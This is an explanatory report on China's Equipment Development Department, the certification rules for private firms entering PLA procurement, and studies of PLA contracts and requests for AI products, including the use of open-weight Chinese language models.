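# China's Equipment Development Department and the entry of private AI firms into military procurement

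## The department and the opening of military buying to private companies

The Equipment Development Department of China's Central Military Commission oversees weapons development and procurement for the whole People's Liberation Army (PLA). The commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the armed forces, and the department is one of the fifteen bodies on its staff. For decades the PLA bought its major weapons almost entirely from a few state-owned conglomerates. Since 2005 the government and the military have invited private companies to compete for some of this work, provided they obtain the official approvals usually known as the "four certificates". This opening has become more important with the rise of artificial intelligence (AI), because civilian companies and universities hold much of the AI expertise that the PLA wants.

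### What the department controls

The department dates from January 2016. Before then, four "general departments" managed the PLA, and one of them, the General Armament Department, handled weapons. The PLA had set it up in 1998 to take over arms buying from a government commission that also ran the arms industry. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) points out that the commission had an interest as both buyer and seller.

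Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 abolished all four general departments. According to *Appendix: Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019), the new Equipment Development Department kept its predecessor's responsibility for researching, developing, testing and evaluating equipment, managing procurement and building information systems. Responsibility for ground-force equipment passed to a new army headquarters. The Science and Technology Commission, which advises the leadership on weapons development and links the armed forces with the defence industry, was also split off and now answers directly to the Central Military Commission.

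The department's formal task is "centralized unified management" of armament. In *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, a study of the reforms, Cheung (2019) thought it more likely to achieve this than its predecessor, which had favoured the ground forces, but he also thought much would depend on its relations with the armament departments of the individual services. The department's first director, Zhang Youxia, had led the old department and reportedly had close ties to Xi. Li Shangfu, whom a corruption case later brought down, succeeded him in 2017.

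Those service departments are also buyers. The navy has an Equipment Department, and so does the Rocket Force, which operates China's strategic missiles. *PLA Navy Equipment Department and Support Department* (Allen 2025) sets out the history of the navy's. Under changes that Bitzinger and colleagues date to 2005, the branches of the PLA choose suppliers by tender, sign the contracts and pay the suppliers directly, which gives the unit placing the order more say over what it receives. The Ministry of National Defense has spoken of a division of labour between the department, the services and the regional theatre commands, but Saunders and colleagues found it unclear how that would work in practice. A company may therefore sell software to the PLA without ever selling to the department, even where the department helped to set the terms of the sale.

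A separate agency on the civilian side of the state, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), regulates the defence industry. According to Cheung, most funding for defence research and development comes from parts of the central budget outside the official defence budget, above all from SASTIND's allocation. A private company that wants to make weapons therefore has to deal with both the department, as customer, and SASTIND, as regulator and funder.

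### The conglomerates' hold on major contracts

China modelled its defence industry on the Soviet command economy, and much of that structure remained after its market reforms. In the mid-2010s ten state corporations controlled the industry's six sectors: nuclear, space and missiles, aviation, shipbuilding, ordnance and electronics. Each sector was closed to outside competition. The PLA typically bought major weapons from a single source, and Cheung found competitive bidding only for non-combat support equipment, such as logistics supplies. The corporations benefited from this arrangement, and their combined profits rose from 15 billion yuan in 2004 to 120 billion in 2015.

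In 1999 the government tried to create competition by splitting each corporation that monopolised its sector in two, but the halves worked on different products and seldom competed. The two aviation companies merged again in 2008. Pricing was another obstacle. The PLA paid a contractor its costs plus a profit of 5 percent, so a company that cut the cost of a job from 100 million yuan to 80 million also cut its profit from 5 million to 4 million. Contracts for complex weapons could be as short as one or two pages and did not specify quality, price or schedule precisely. In 2014 the General Armament Department announced wider trials of other pricing methods, despite fierce opposition from the industry.

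This history explains why the PLA might want private suppliers even where their technology is no better. Bitzinger and colleagues note that civilian organisations pay more attention to the PLA's requests than the conglomerates do, partly because they have less bargaining power.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology and resources. An earlier policy, under Deng Xiaoping, mostly pushed arms factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the idea of fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and took the chair of a new central commission for it in 2017. Lafferty (2019), in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, traces its appeal to Chinese planners' worries that the defence budget could not pay for everything the PLA wanted and that disruptive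 technology had begun to come from civilian laboratories more often than from military ones. China's national AI plan of July 2017 explicitly called for using corporate and civilian advances in AI for national defence. Officials were slower to carry out the policy. They waited for orders from above, some treated any contact between soldiers and civilians as a success, and Xi himself complained that the work lacked intensity. The Chinese government has used the phrase less in public in recent years, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), see no change in the aims behind it.

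### The first invitations

The opening to private business began before Xi's strategy. In February 2005 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy on the private economy that let private investors into formerly closed sectors, including the defence industry (China Daily, 2005). That May, SASTIND's predecessor, the Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, announced that it would issue around 300 licences to develop and produce weapons in the second half of the year. Private and even foreign-funded ventures could apply on equal terms for certain categories, according to China Daily's *Paving way for private biz going into military* (2005). In 2007 the commission issued general guidance for private companies, which CSET has translated as *Guiding Opinions on the Participation of the Non-Publicly Owned Sector* (2007).

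Permission to compete was of limited use to companies that could not find out what the PLA wanted to buy. From 2009, SASTIND and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a yearly catalogue of dozens of projects open to civilian organisations. The PLA first published a list of its equipment suppliers in June 2011, which Military Periscope's *Reforms Aimed At Military Suppliers* (2011) linked to letting civilian manufacturers bid. A forum in May 2014 released about 200 weapons procurement items. It drew interest from more than 100 private companies and led to scores of cooperation agreements.

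### The weapons procurement website

On 4 January 2015 the General Armament Department launched the All-Army Weapons and Equipment Procurement Information Network, the PLA's first authorised clearing house for defence procurement notices. Bitzinger and colleagues credit the launch to the Equipment Development Department, but that body did not exist for another year, and reports from the day, including Business Standard's *China launches website for military weapons procurement* (2015), name the General Armament Department. The Equipment Development Department took over the site in the reorganisation and, according to Lafferty, has run it since.

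The site carries the PLA's equipment needs, procurement notices, policies, lists of companies and information on technology. It started with 350 items. International Business Times' *China launches weapons procurement website* mentions two of them, wheeled 4G base stations and composite materials, which are a fair indication of the level at which a private company could hope to enter the market. The plan was to post new requirements mainly on the first working days of January and July. China Daily's *PLA launches website for military equipment procurement* (2015) lists three kinds of user with different permissions: visitors, registered users and certified users.

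The largest single opening reported in the press came in 2017, when the department released information on more than 2,000 projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan, or about $870 million. To bid for a project, a company had to write a proposal to meet the posted requirements and submit it for evaluation. Zhou, drawing on the PLA's newspaper, reports in *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies* that 531 of the requirements involved classified information. An unnamed officer said including these could help set clearer standards for bids.

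The release's more than 2,000 projects were worth six billion yuan in total, well under 1 percent of the PLA's annual budget, and averaged less than 3 million yuan (around $430,000) each. Posted requirements also do not always lead to open competition. Lafferty counts more than 1,000 projects put up for competitive bid in 2016 and again in 2017, and the PLA hoped to double that number by 2020. Still, a thousand competitions a year was a real change for an industry used to single-source awards.

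The department has also used the site to share military technology with companies. Its National Defense Intellectual Property Office, which handles patents with military uses, declassified 2,346 of these patents in March 2017 and posted them there. It added 4,038 more in April 2018, in fields that included materials, radar reconnaissance and satellite navigation.

### The general procurement network

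The PLA has a second website, the PLA Procurement Network, which is almost ten years older than the first and easy to confuse with it. Ma (2005) reported in *Military opens material procurement website* that it opened in October 2005 under an office of the General Logistics Department, which was then in charge of supplies. It covered 21 categories of general goods, from cereals and live animals to machinery, vehicles and aircraft. The General Armament Department remained responsible for weapons. The website's buyers were the navy, the air force, the missile force, the logistics department and the seven regional commands of the time. Suppliers could use it to read notices and policies and lodge complaints.

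The Logistics Support Department took over the General Logistics Department's duties in 2016 and has a part in military contracting, so it is the most likely operator of the general network today, though this is an inference from the reorganisation. Many of the PLA's AI notices appear on the general network. A notice there is evidence that some military unit wanted to buy something, but not that the Equipment Development Department was the buyer.

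### How far the opening went

On 4 December 2017 the State Council issued a circular that let private capital buy into state defence companies, except in special fields such as strategic weapons, and promised to cut the number of permits for weapons production. Two days later SASTIND's chief engineer, Long Hongshan, told reporters that his agency would list the companies qualified for military contracts, regardless of ownership, and would treat state and private firms equally when allocating state funds. He also promised rules for public bidding on weapons, subsystems and components. Zhao (2017) reported these commitments in *Private firms to get more military contracts* and observed that state contractors still dominated the research, development and production of the PLA's weapons.

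The conglomerates dominate some stages of arms production much more than others. Bitzinger and colleagues cite a Chinese trade paper that divides the work into four stages. The conglomerates carry out final assembly, the most expensive and secret stage, and their own companies and institutes also dominate the making of whole systems such as engines and avionics. Private companies mostly work at the two lower stages, parts and materials. Parts include high-end chips and processors, which the defence industry has had trouble making for itself and which civilian companies can often supply because they have better access to foreign technology. AI does not fit neatly into a scheme made for ships and aircraft, but a model or computing server that goes into a larger military system most resembles a part.

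Secrecy also limits private involvement. When the Rocket Force hired 13 private-sector experts as consultants on five-year contracts, its first such recruits, the retired PLA colonel Yue Gang predicted that they would remain in a supporting role to state institutions for security reasons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's military recruits private experts to work on defence technology projects*.

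CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* identifies public PLA requests for sensitive capabilities in space, cyber and psychological operations, and suggests that they were so detailed probably because the PLA was trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defense industry. Classified purchases do not appear in the public notices, and the PLA awards other contracts by invitation or to a single supplier without competition. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that performs well on a public contract can gain access to this closed market, where margins are sometimes better than on civilian sales. The public record is therefore most useful for identifying private suppliers early, and may not show their later contracts once the PLA trusts them.

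## What the rules require of a private supplier

The approvals a private company needs depend on what it makes, whether the work is classified, and whether it sells to the military directly or through another contractor. In July 2007 COSTIND, SASTIND's predecessor, sent provincial offices the *Guide to the Participation of the Non-Publicly Owned Sector* (2007), which gave detailed instructions on the permits. SASTIND's *Implementation Opinions on Encouraging and Channeling Private Capital* (2012) required private companies to obtain a production licence and a contractor qualification for weapons work, and a secrecy qualification if the work was classified. A 2014 policy document, translated by CSET (2014), listed these together with quality certification. The qualifications a company needed varied with the classification and sensitivity of the contract, and officials promised a system of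 review by category before the end of 2014.

The table shows the requirements as of July 2026. It is based mainly on Hamamoto (2026), *What Are China's "Four Military Certifications" (军工四证)?*, a guide from a Japanese seller of export-control software. The guide is a secondary source, and official texts support some parts of it better than others.

| Certificate | What it covers | Who decides | When a company needs it |
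|---|---|---|---|
| Production licence | Developing and making listed weapons and equipment | SASTIND; provincial defence-industry offices handle less important items | The product is in the licensing catalogue |
| Secrecy qualification | Protecting state secrets | The national secrecy administration with SASTIND and the military (Level 1); provincial secrecy bureaus (Level 2) | The work is classified |
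| Quality certification | Quality management under GJB 9001 | SASTIND and the military's equipment departments | It develops, makes or maintains equipment, often as a subcontractor too |
| Contractor qualification | General fitness to supply the military | The department, through the services' equipment departments and military representatives | It sells directly to the military |

### The production licence

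SASTIND issues the production licence, and the military takes part in the decision. Under Article 5 of the *Measures for the Implementation of Weaponry Research and Production Licensing* (2010), SASTIND makes licensing policy, examines applications for the more important Category 1 licences, and issues and revokes licences. Provincial offices receive and review Category 2 applications.

Article 6 gave the General Armament Department a part in almost every step. The department helped write the policy and the licensing catalogue, reviewed applications alongside SASTIND and gave its opinion on penalties. It also arranged for military representatives to join inspections of applicants' premises. The PLA posts these representatives to suppliers and regions to oversee contracts. The Equipment Development Department issued the 2018 edition of the catalogue jointly with SASTIND, so it has taken over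 at least that part of the work.

A company needs the licence only for items in the catalogue. Article 2 of the 2010 measures covers complete weapons, their systems and the products made specially to go into them, and exempts theoretical and basic research. A licence lasts five years. According to Hamamoto, an applicant must already hold a secrecy qualification, so a company making a listed product needs both.

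### The licensing catalogue and AI software

The catalogue had about 4,900 items in 2000. In September 2015, SASTIND and the General Armament Department cut it to 755 items in 11 categories, about a third of the length of the 2005 edition. Defense Mirror's *China Liberalizes Private Entry Into Defence Research* (2015) quotes a SASTIND official, Wang Xin, as saying that restrictions now applied only to arms closely related to strategic security, public security and state secrets. Companies still needed licences for auxiliary products important to the listed weapons.

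On 27 December 2018 SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department cut the list again, by 62 percent, to 285 items in seven categories. These figures come from a broker's note by Wei (2019), *2018 年武器装备科研生产许可目录正式发布，军民深度融合进一步推进*, which draws on a report in the PLA's newspaper. The new edition removed most items for single devices and components. It also removed general military electronic equipment, electronic components, and the categories for special materials and electromechanical devices.

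Most AI software probably does not need a licence, though this is harder to establish because, according to Hamamoto, the catalogue is not public. A general image-recognition program is hardly a product made specially for one weapon, and a program delivered as part of a larger system resembles the component-level items that officials removed in 2018. A company that develops a whole missile guidance system containing AI might need a licence, because officials removed *general* military electronics, which implies that some specialised electronics stayed on the list. A company in doubt has to ask its local defence-industry office.

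### The secrecy qualification

For many AI companies, the secrecy qualification is likely to be a greater obstacle than the licence, because it restricts who may own and run the company. Hamamoto reports that investors from outside mainland China, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, may not control the company or invest in it directly, and their combined indirect stake may not exceed 20 percent. Directors, senior managers and staff on classified work must be Chinese nationals without permanent residency abroad, and may not be married to anyone from outside the mainland. A start-up that has raised money from foreign venture funds may have to buy them out before it applies.

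These limits are stricter than those in 2005, when even foreign-funded ventures could apply for some licences. By 2012 SASTIND was encouraging only domestic private capital.

Preparing an application also takes considerable practical work. BMCA, a Beijing industry association for military-civil fusion, sets out the steps in its *Specification for consultation service of confidentiality qualification identification* (2022), a guide for consultants who coach applicants. The consultant first checks foreign shareholdings, nationalities and marriages. The applicant then sets up a secrecy committee, fits out secure rooms, writes rules on 16 subjects, from classified computers to press publicity, and keeps 25 kinds of record. Its staff sit a mock examination, in which at least 80 percent should score well. The person who controls the company must also promise to stay in control during the application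 and while the qualification lasts, which is awkward for a start-up that expects to sell more shares.

Secrecy qualification had three levels until July 2021, when the authorities stopped accepting applications for the lowest. Hamamoto describes the change as a consolidation. A company that wants to do only "confidential" work, the least sensitive class, now has to apply for Level 2, which also covers "secret" work. Level 1 is for top-secret work. The change may therefore make it harder for a small newcomer to qualify.

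### Quality certification and the contractor qualification

Quality certification is based on GJB 9001C, *Quality management systems requirements*, which the department issued in May 2017. It adds military requirements to the international standard ISO 9001, clause by clause. Many of the additions, such as those on reliability and environmental conditions, suit hardware. A company that develops military software must also run its development process at the level set by separate military software standards. The company needs the customer's consent to omit any requirement, and its chief executive is responsible for the quality of the final product. The standard also applies to subcontractors, because "customer" includes a buyer further up the supply chain.

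The contractor qualification is broader, and the department has more direct authority over it than over the other certificates. Successful applicants enter a register of PLA equipment contractors for five years. According to BMCA's *Specification for qualification examination and consultation service of equipment contractor* (2022), reviewers look at legal status, technical ability, quality management, finances, record of performance and secrecy. The applicant supplies three years of audited accounts, which reviewers can use to find six financial ratios, and its legal representative declares that it committed no major legal violations in that period. Patents and software copyrights count as evidence of technical ability. A company without a secrecy certificate can submit a written undertaking to protect secrets, so the contractor qualification does not always depend on the secrecy qualification.

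The qualification extends to software. In its *Terms for equipment procurement contract surveillance* (2023), the department defines equipment to include information systems and software. The definition BMCA used a year earlier covered only weapons, weapon systems and the military technical devices that go with them. An AI program bought for military operations can therefore be "equipment" and require a qualified contractor, even if its maker needs no production licence.

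Hamamoto reports that from October 2017 the authorities merged quality certification into the contractor review, a reform known as "two certificates in one". This spared companies a second review and kept the quality requirements. Reviewers check compliance with GJB 9001 during the same examination and note it on the contractor certificate, so some people in the industry now speak of three certificates. Subcontractors outside the register can still obtain the quality certificate separately. The department's later standards are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In 2023 the department still defined quality certification as a separate activity, but it covered the supervision of quality systems and of contractor qualifications in a single standard. Most likely, direct suppliers in 2026 go through one examination and many subcontractors obtain a separate quality certificate.

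### The 2021 trial for civilian products

In 2021 the department began a trial of lighter rules for companies that work mainly in civilian technology. Grevatt reports in *China launches 'deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors* that the rules are called administrative measures for the registration of "military-elected civilian equipment contractors". "Military-elected civilian equipment" means civilian products that the military chooses to use. The department's 2023 definitions describe them as goods made to national or industry civilian standards that also meet the forces' needs.

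The department wanted to reduce paperwork and increase competition, and planned to extend the system if the trial succeeded. The system's name suggests that such suppliers register instead of undergoing the full contractor examination, but it is unclear which checks the department dropped and whether it extended the trial nationwide. An AI company could benefit if it sells the military the same software it sells to factories or city governments. It would have a weaker case for using the system if it retrained the software on military images or rewrote it to work with a weapon.

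### Supervision after entry

A company that passes these reviews stays under inspection. Since 1 October 2023, the department's *Requirements for quality management system and qualification surveillance of eligible equipment contractor* (2023), or GJB 11060, has governed how military representatives supervise qualified contractors. The representatives make a yearly plan, visit the company or examine its documents, and may carry out a special inspection when something serious happens.

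Supervisors check for changes in the company's capital structure, business scope and premises, and for the departure of core technical staff. They read the auditor's opinion on its accounts and track how it spends money from military contracts. They also check whether its secrecy qualification is still valid and whether it has had any serious leaks. They look at how the company assesses its own suppliers, whether it pays them, and what it does if a supply chain breaks. For an AI company, that could plausibly include questions about chips and rented computing power.

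When representatives find an ordinary problem, they issue a written notice, the company corrects the fault by a deadline, and they verify the result. They report major matters to higher authorities. GJB 11060 lists 13 of these and adds a general clause for anything else that affects the qualification. The 13 include leaks, bribery, bid-rigging and submitting seriously false documents, but also ordinary events for a technology company, such as a stock-market listing or a major change of premises. A company must also stay within the range of products named on its certificate. If it signs a military contract outside that range without an additional review, the representatives must report it.

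The inspection form lists "private enterprise" as one of four company types, but the checks are the same for all four. The standard contains no penalties of its own.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm of 40 people sells software that recognises vehicles in video. A state-owned institute is building a control station for military drones and wants to include the software.

As a subcontractor, the firm probably needs no production licence, though the institute needs one if the catalogue covers the drone system. The firm may not need the contractor qualification either, since it has no contract with the military. But the institute will probably ask for quality certification under GJB 9001C, and the firm will have to document how it develops and tests its software. If it trains the program only on commercial footage, it may need no secrecy qualification. It needs at least Level 2 before the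 institute can give it classified drone imagery. If a foreign fund holds a quarter of the firm through a Chinese holding company, that stake has to fall to 20 percent or less before the firm can get the secrecy qualification.

Military representatives may already supervise contracts between a main contractor and its suppliers at this stage. The department's 2023 definitions allow this if the product is a key or important subsystem, or if the military has singled it out.

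Two years later an army unit wants to buy the program directly. The firm applies for the contractor qualification, using software from the department's procurement website. Reviewers make a preliminary visit, the firm corrects the problems they find and applies again, and a formal inspection follows. A firm only two and a half years old will struggle to produce the required three years of audited accounts. If the army wants the unmodified commercial version, the firm might qualify for the lighter registration that the department tried out in 2021.

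If the firm obtains a certificate for image-recognition software and the army then asks for a system that also steers the drone towards a vehicle, the firm must have the certificate extended before it signs a contract. It should also check whether the new product is in the licensing catalogue. Even if the underlying model has hardly changed, the firm is now selling a different kind of product.

### The dispute over entry barriers

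Official documents support the complaint that the certificates keep newcomers out. In the 2014 policy that CSET translated, officials acknowledged poor connections between the separate systems, cumbersome reviews, long approval times and high thresholds. They promised to reduce duplicate reviews and set up common offices for applications. They expected private companies to be doing more military work, and at a higher level, by the end of 2015. The State Council (2017) repeated the promise of simpler entry.

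Some of the barriers have good reasons behind them. In the introduction to GJB 9001C, the department justifies its extra requirements by citing the harsh conditions in which forces use equipment and the lives that depend on it. A buyer of recognition software has similar reasons to ask how the developer tested it and who else can see the data. The 2014 policy also paired lower thresholds with stronger supervision. The inspections under GJB 11060 are part of that trade-off, because the PLA can admit a company more easily if it can keep checking it afterwards.

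The reforms have helped hardware makers most. The largest measurable change is the shorter licensing catalogue, which means many makers of parts and electronics no longer need a production licence. Most AI software companies probably never needed one. Merging the quality and contractor reviews helps any company that sells directly. The ownership limits on classified work remain, and they may rule out a company with foreign investors before any inspection takes place.

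A company outside the catalogue could be at a tax disadvantage. Under the rules Wei described in 2019, a supplier needed a production licence to claim exemption from the 16 percent value-added tax on military sales, even for products no longer in the catalogue. A newcomer with nothing to license therefore could not claim the exemption, although an established contractor could keep it through a licence for other products. Wei estimated that a company with a 40 percent gross margin would lose 59 million yuan of net profit on sales of 1 billion yuan if it had to pay the tax and could not raise its prices.

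Consultants sell help with meeting the rules. Thirteen companies, a research institute and the association drafted BMCA's guidance on the contractor qualification, and its stated purpose is to help applicants pass quickly. A large state contractor can spread the cost of committees, secure rooms and audits over many contracts, but a small AI company may have to pay for them before it wins its first.

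## What procurement records show about AI suppliers

About 1,000 private companies held licences for weapons work in 2015, and the number of listed private companies in the defence business rose from 25 in 2014 to 143 in 2024. These counts show that new private companies entered the business, but they cover all kinds of equipment and miss AI companies that need no licence and are not listed. The notices that military buyers publish are better evidence on AI. A request for proposals describes what a buyer wants, and an award notice names the company that won the contract. CSET has published three large studies of these notices.

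### The contracts of 2020

The earliest of the three is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), for which Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They searched the 18,354 public equipment awards for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 results. They removed 180 with no clear link to AI, such as awards for automatic drilling equipment. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

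Of the 273 suppliers the researchers could identify in these contracts, 166 (61 percent) were private companies. Most suppliers won a single contract. The private companies were typically small, with fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital. In its summary, CSET describes most of the suppliers as private technology companies founded after 2010, but only 108 (40 percent) fit that description.

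The contracts were also small. Those with a stated price averaged $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. The study's much larger estimate, that the PLA spends over $1.6 billion a year on AI, is an extrapolation. It matches the result of multiplying AI's 1.9 percent share of contracts by the PLA's total equipment budget of about $86 billion, a calculation that assumes the public contracts reflect the military's priorities.

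### The award notices of 2023–24

For their 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues built a larger collection of 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found candidates using a long list of Chinese keywords, then tested each one in two ways. The first test checked the project's title against further lists of words that pointed towards or away from AI. The second used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify the notice based on a definition of what counted as AI-related. If the two tests agreed, the researchers accepted the result, and if not, a person decided.

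The researchers used a broad definition that excluded medical systems but included anything that *may* involve developing or using AI, hardware that may contain or support it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. Drones, simulators and virtual-reality equipment could all qualify. The notices therefore cover the market for AI and related products, some of which may contain little AI.

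In total, 1,560 organisations won at least one of these contracts. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 439 that won two or more. If a company's website named a parent company, they credited its contracts to the parent, which reduced the number of repeat winners to 338. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership, 55 were research institutions, and 40 were state-owned enterprises.

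Some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing, so only May through December can be compared fairly across the two years. The number of notices in those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16 percent. The disclosed value rose by 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million.

The private share of suppliers, 61 percent for 2020 and 72 percent in these figures, was measured too differently to show whether private suppliers have gained ground. The 2020 figure covers all identified suppliers, while the later one covers only repeat winners. The two studies also defined both AI and ownership differently.

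### Number against value

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, and state-owned enterprises won the most money.

| Repeat winners, 2023–24 | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract | Contracts without a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
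| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

The figures come from McFaul and colleagues, except for the number of contracts won by state-owned enterprises, which is an estimate. Dividing the total disclosed value of these enterprises' contracts by their average contract value gives about 325 contracts with a disclosed price. Including the 21 percent of contracts without one brings the total to around 410.

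Among suppliers that won more than one contract, nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts but only 26 percent of the disclosed money. A typical nontraditional vendor won about three contracts in two years, while a state-owned enterprise, counted together with its subsidiaries, won about ten. Research institutes belonging to the state conglomerates won $132.9 million from 121 contracts, more money than all 243 nontraditional vendors combined. A few large contracts may account for part of the gap. For example, one of these institutes, in Nanjing, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and apply large amounts of data.

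Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to defence. The electronics conglomerate CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any enterprise, while iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. But nontraditional vendors made up three-quarters of the organisations with two to nine contracts.

The breakdown also leaves out 1,222 organisations that won only one contract each, which the study did not sort by ownership. They account for well over a third of the notices and about $148 million of the $535.5 million in disclosed value. Nobody has checked whether most of them are small private companies, but it seems plausible, and if so, the table understates the newcomers' share.

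Civilian expertise also reaches the PLA through universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, though the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates it as a low risk for defence links. One of those five was for software to help unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings.

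### Are the newcomers private, and do they compete?

Nontraditional vendors are not necessarily private in the ordinary sense. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, and they think many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. One such vendor, a drone maker, had taken large investments from two regional governments. The category is more useful for finding companies outside the old conglomerates than for measuring how much of the work goes to companies without state ties.

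Most of these vendors are young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting military-civil fusion. But Chinese technology companies were booming generally in those years, and the notices don't record why any firm was founded. Fedasiuk and colleagues had credited fusion with speeding up the PLA's access to AI, whereas McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible. Their caution is justified, because the data begin in 2023 and don't cover AI purchases before the reforms.

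The study's evidence on competition is weaker than it looks. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues see these similar rates as a challenge to the idea that state companies face little competition. They acknowledge that each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the win rates leave out bids that ranked fourth or lower.

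The comparison also includes only companies that had already won at least twice, so the rates don't show how often newcomers fail, or how many never bid because they lack a certificate. Some of the notices announce purchases from a single chosen supplier, without competition. Still, the similar rates suggest that a company outside the state sector can win repeatedly once it is established.

Secret contracts are also missing, which probably affects the total value more than the number of contracts. In the 2020 collection, about a quarter of all notices were marked confidential or secret. The proportion was around 12 percent for award announcements but more than half for notices setting out military requirements, so outsiders can see more of the PLA's purchases than of the needs it has identified. Including secret contracts would probably widen the conglomerates' lead in contract value, though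 it could also add some sales by private companies.

### What the PLA asks for

CSET's *Wish List* study of February 2026 covers the same two years from the buyer's side, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals. The researchers found them with the same method and read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

Many requests are specific enough for a software company to start planning the work. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a system that would score people by how many dangerous websites they had registered on and how dangerous those sites were. A third wanted AI to test the strength of encryption methods, apparently including one that the Japanese government used until 2013.

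Budgets were mostly small, and buyers often wanted the finished product three to six months after signing. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. CSET attributes this to the PLA trying out prototypes and expecting some to fail, which fits the low prices in the award notices. Short deadlines favour companies that already have a working product and their paperwork in order, since a newcomer could easily spend that long obtaining certificates.

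Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which CSET thinks shuts out some innovative start-ups. The contractor qualification's requirement for three years of audited accounts has much the same effect. By 2023, companies from the 2015–17 wave were old enough to bid on these requests, but those founded during the generative AI boom were not.

These requests are evidence only of demand. CSET does not know whether the resulting products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. It did not count the requests by type of technology because many were too vague or covered several types. It also did not cite individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check its reading of them.

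### How an open model reaches the PLA

The supplier named in an award notice may not have made the AI. This has become more important as Chinese companies release their language models openly. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Users had already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

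A military unit that wants a system to translate foreign documents and answer questions about them can buy one from an integrator, a company that builds systems from components made by others. The integrator can download an open model, install it on servers inside the unit's closed network, adapt it with military documents, connect it to the unit's databases and add a screen for the analysts. The integrator signs the contract, holds any required certificates and receives the money. The model's developer does not have to be paid or even know about the sale.

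*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick based on the same research programme, describes two requests that fit this pattern. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, extract information, draft documents and analyse flight paths. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models.

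Sometimes the PLA may not need an integrator either. In May 2025 one of its research laboratories asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support modelling work with DeepSeek and Qwen. The request was for hardware, and the laboratory could have downloaded the models itself.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They report that private companies won most of the contracts and suggest that these companies respond faster than state-owned enterprises, which is a reasonable explanation. The article gives no totals for the two groups, so the size of the majority is unknown. Reuters reporters saw only a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek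 and one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a privately owned company cleared for classified work. It builds computing systems mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips, and its known defence contracts are for hardware, so a "DeepSeek contract" with such a company may be largely a sale of servers. A company can win an order by being cheaper or quicker than rivals who could also have done the job, so Shanxi 100 Trust's success is not enough to support Cheung and Lau's inference that traditional suppliers cannot meet the demand.

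The *Wish List* study makes a similar mistake when it cites the requests for DeepSeek's models, and the company's founding in 2023, as proof that the three-year rule was not universal. The rule applies to the bidder, so an integrator founded in 2012 could satisfy it while supplying a newly released model.

A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore evidence that a military buyer wanted its model. The tender alone cannot show whether DeepSeek took part in the sale, because a developer could be helping an integrator without the tender disclosing it. The same caution applies to foreign developers. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted language models from both foreign and Chinese developers for intelligence work.

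Supplier counts therefore miss some of the civilian AI that the PLA uses. Only five of the 338 repeat winners are headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based.

### Whose purchases the records cover

Little of this evidence concerns the Equipment Development Department as a buyer. Twelve organisations account for 326 of the 343 AI contracts from 2020, and the department is not one of them. It could have placed at most the remaining 17, which would make it a minor customer. The largest buyer was CASC, a state-owned space and missile conglomerate, with 82 contracts. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space and cyber operations, had 65, the ground force 58 and the navy 51.

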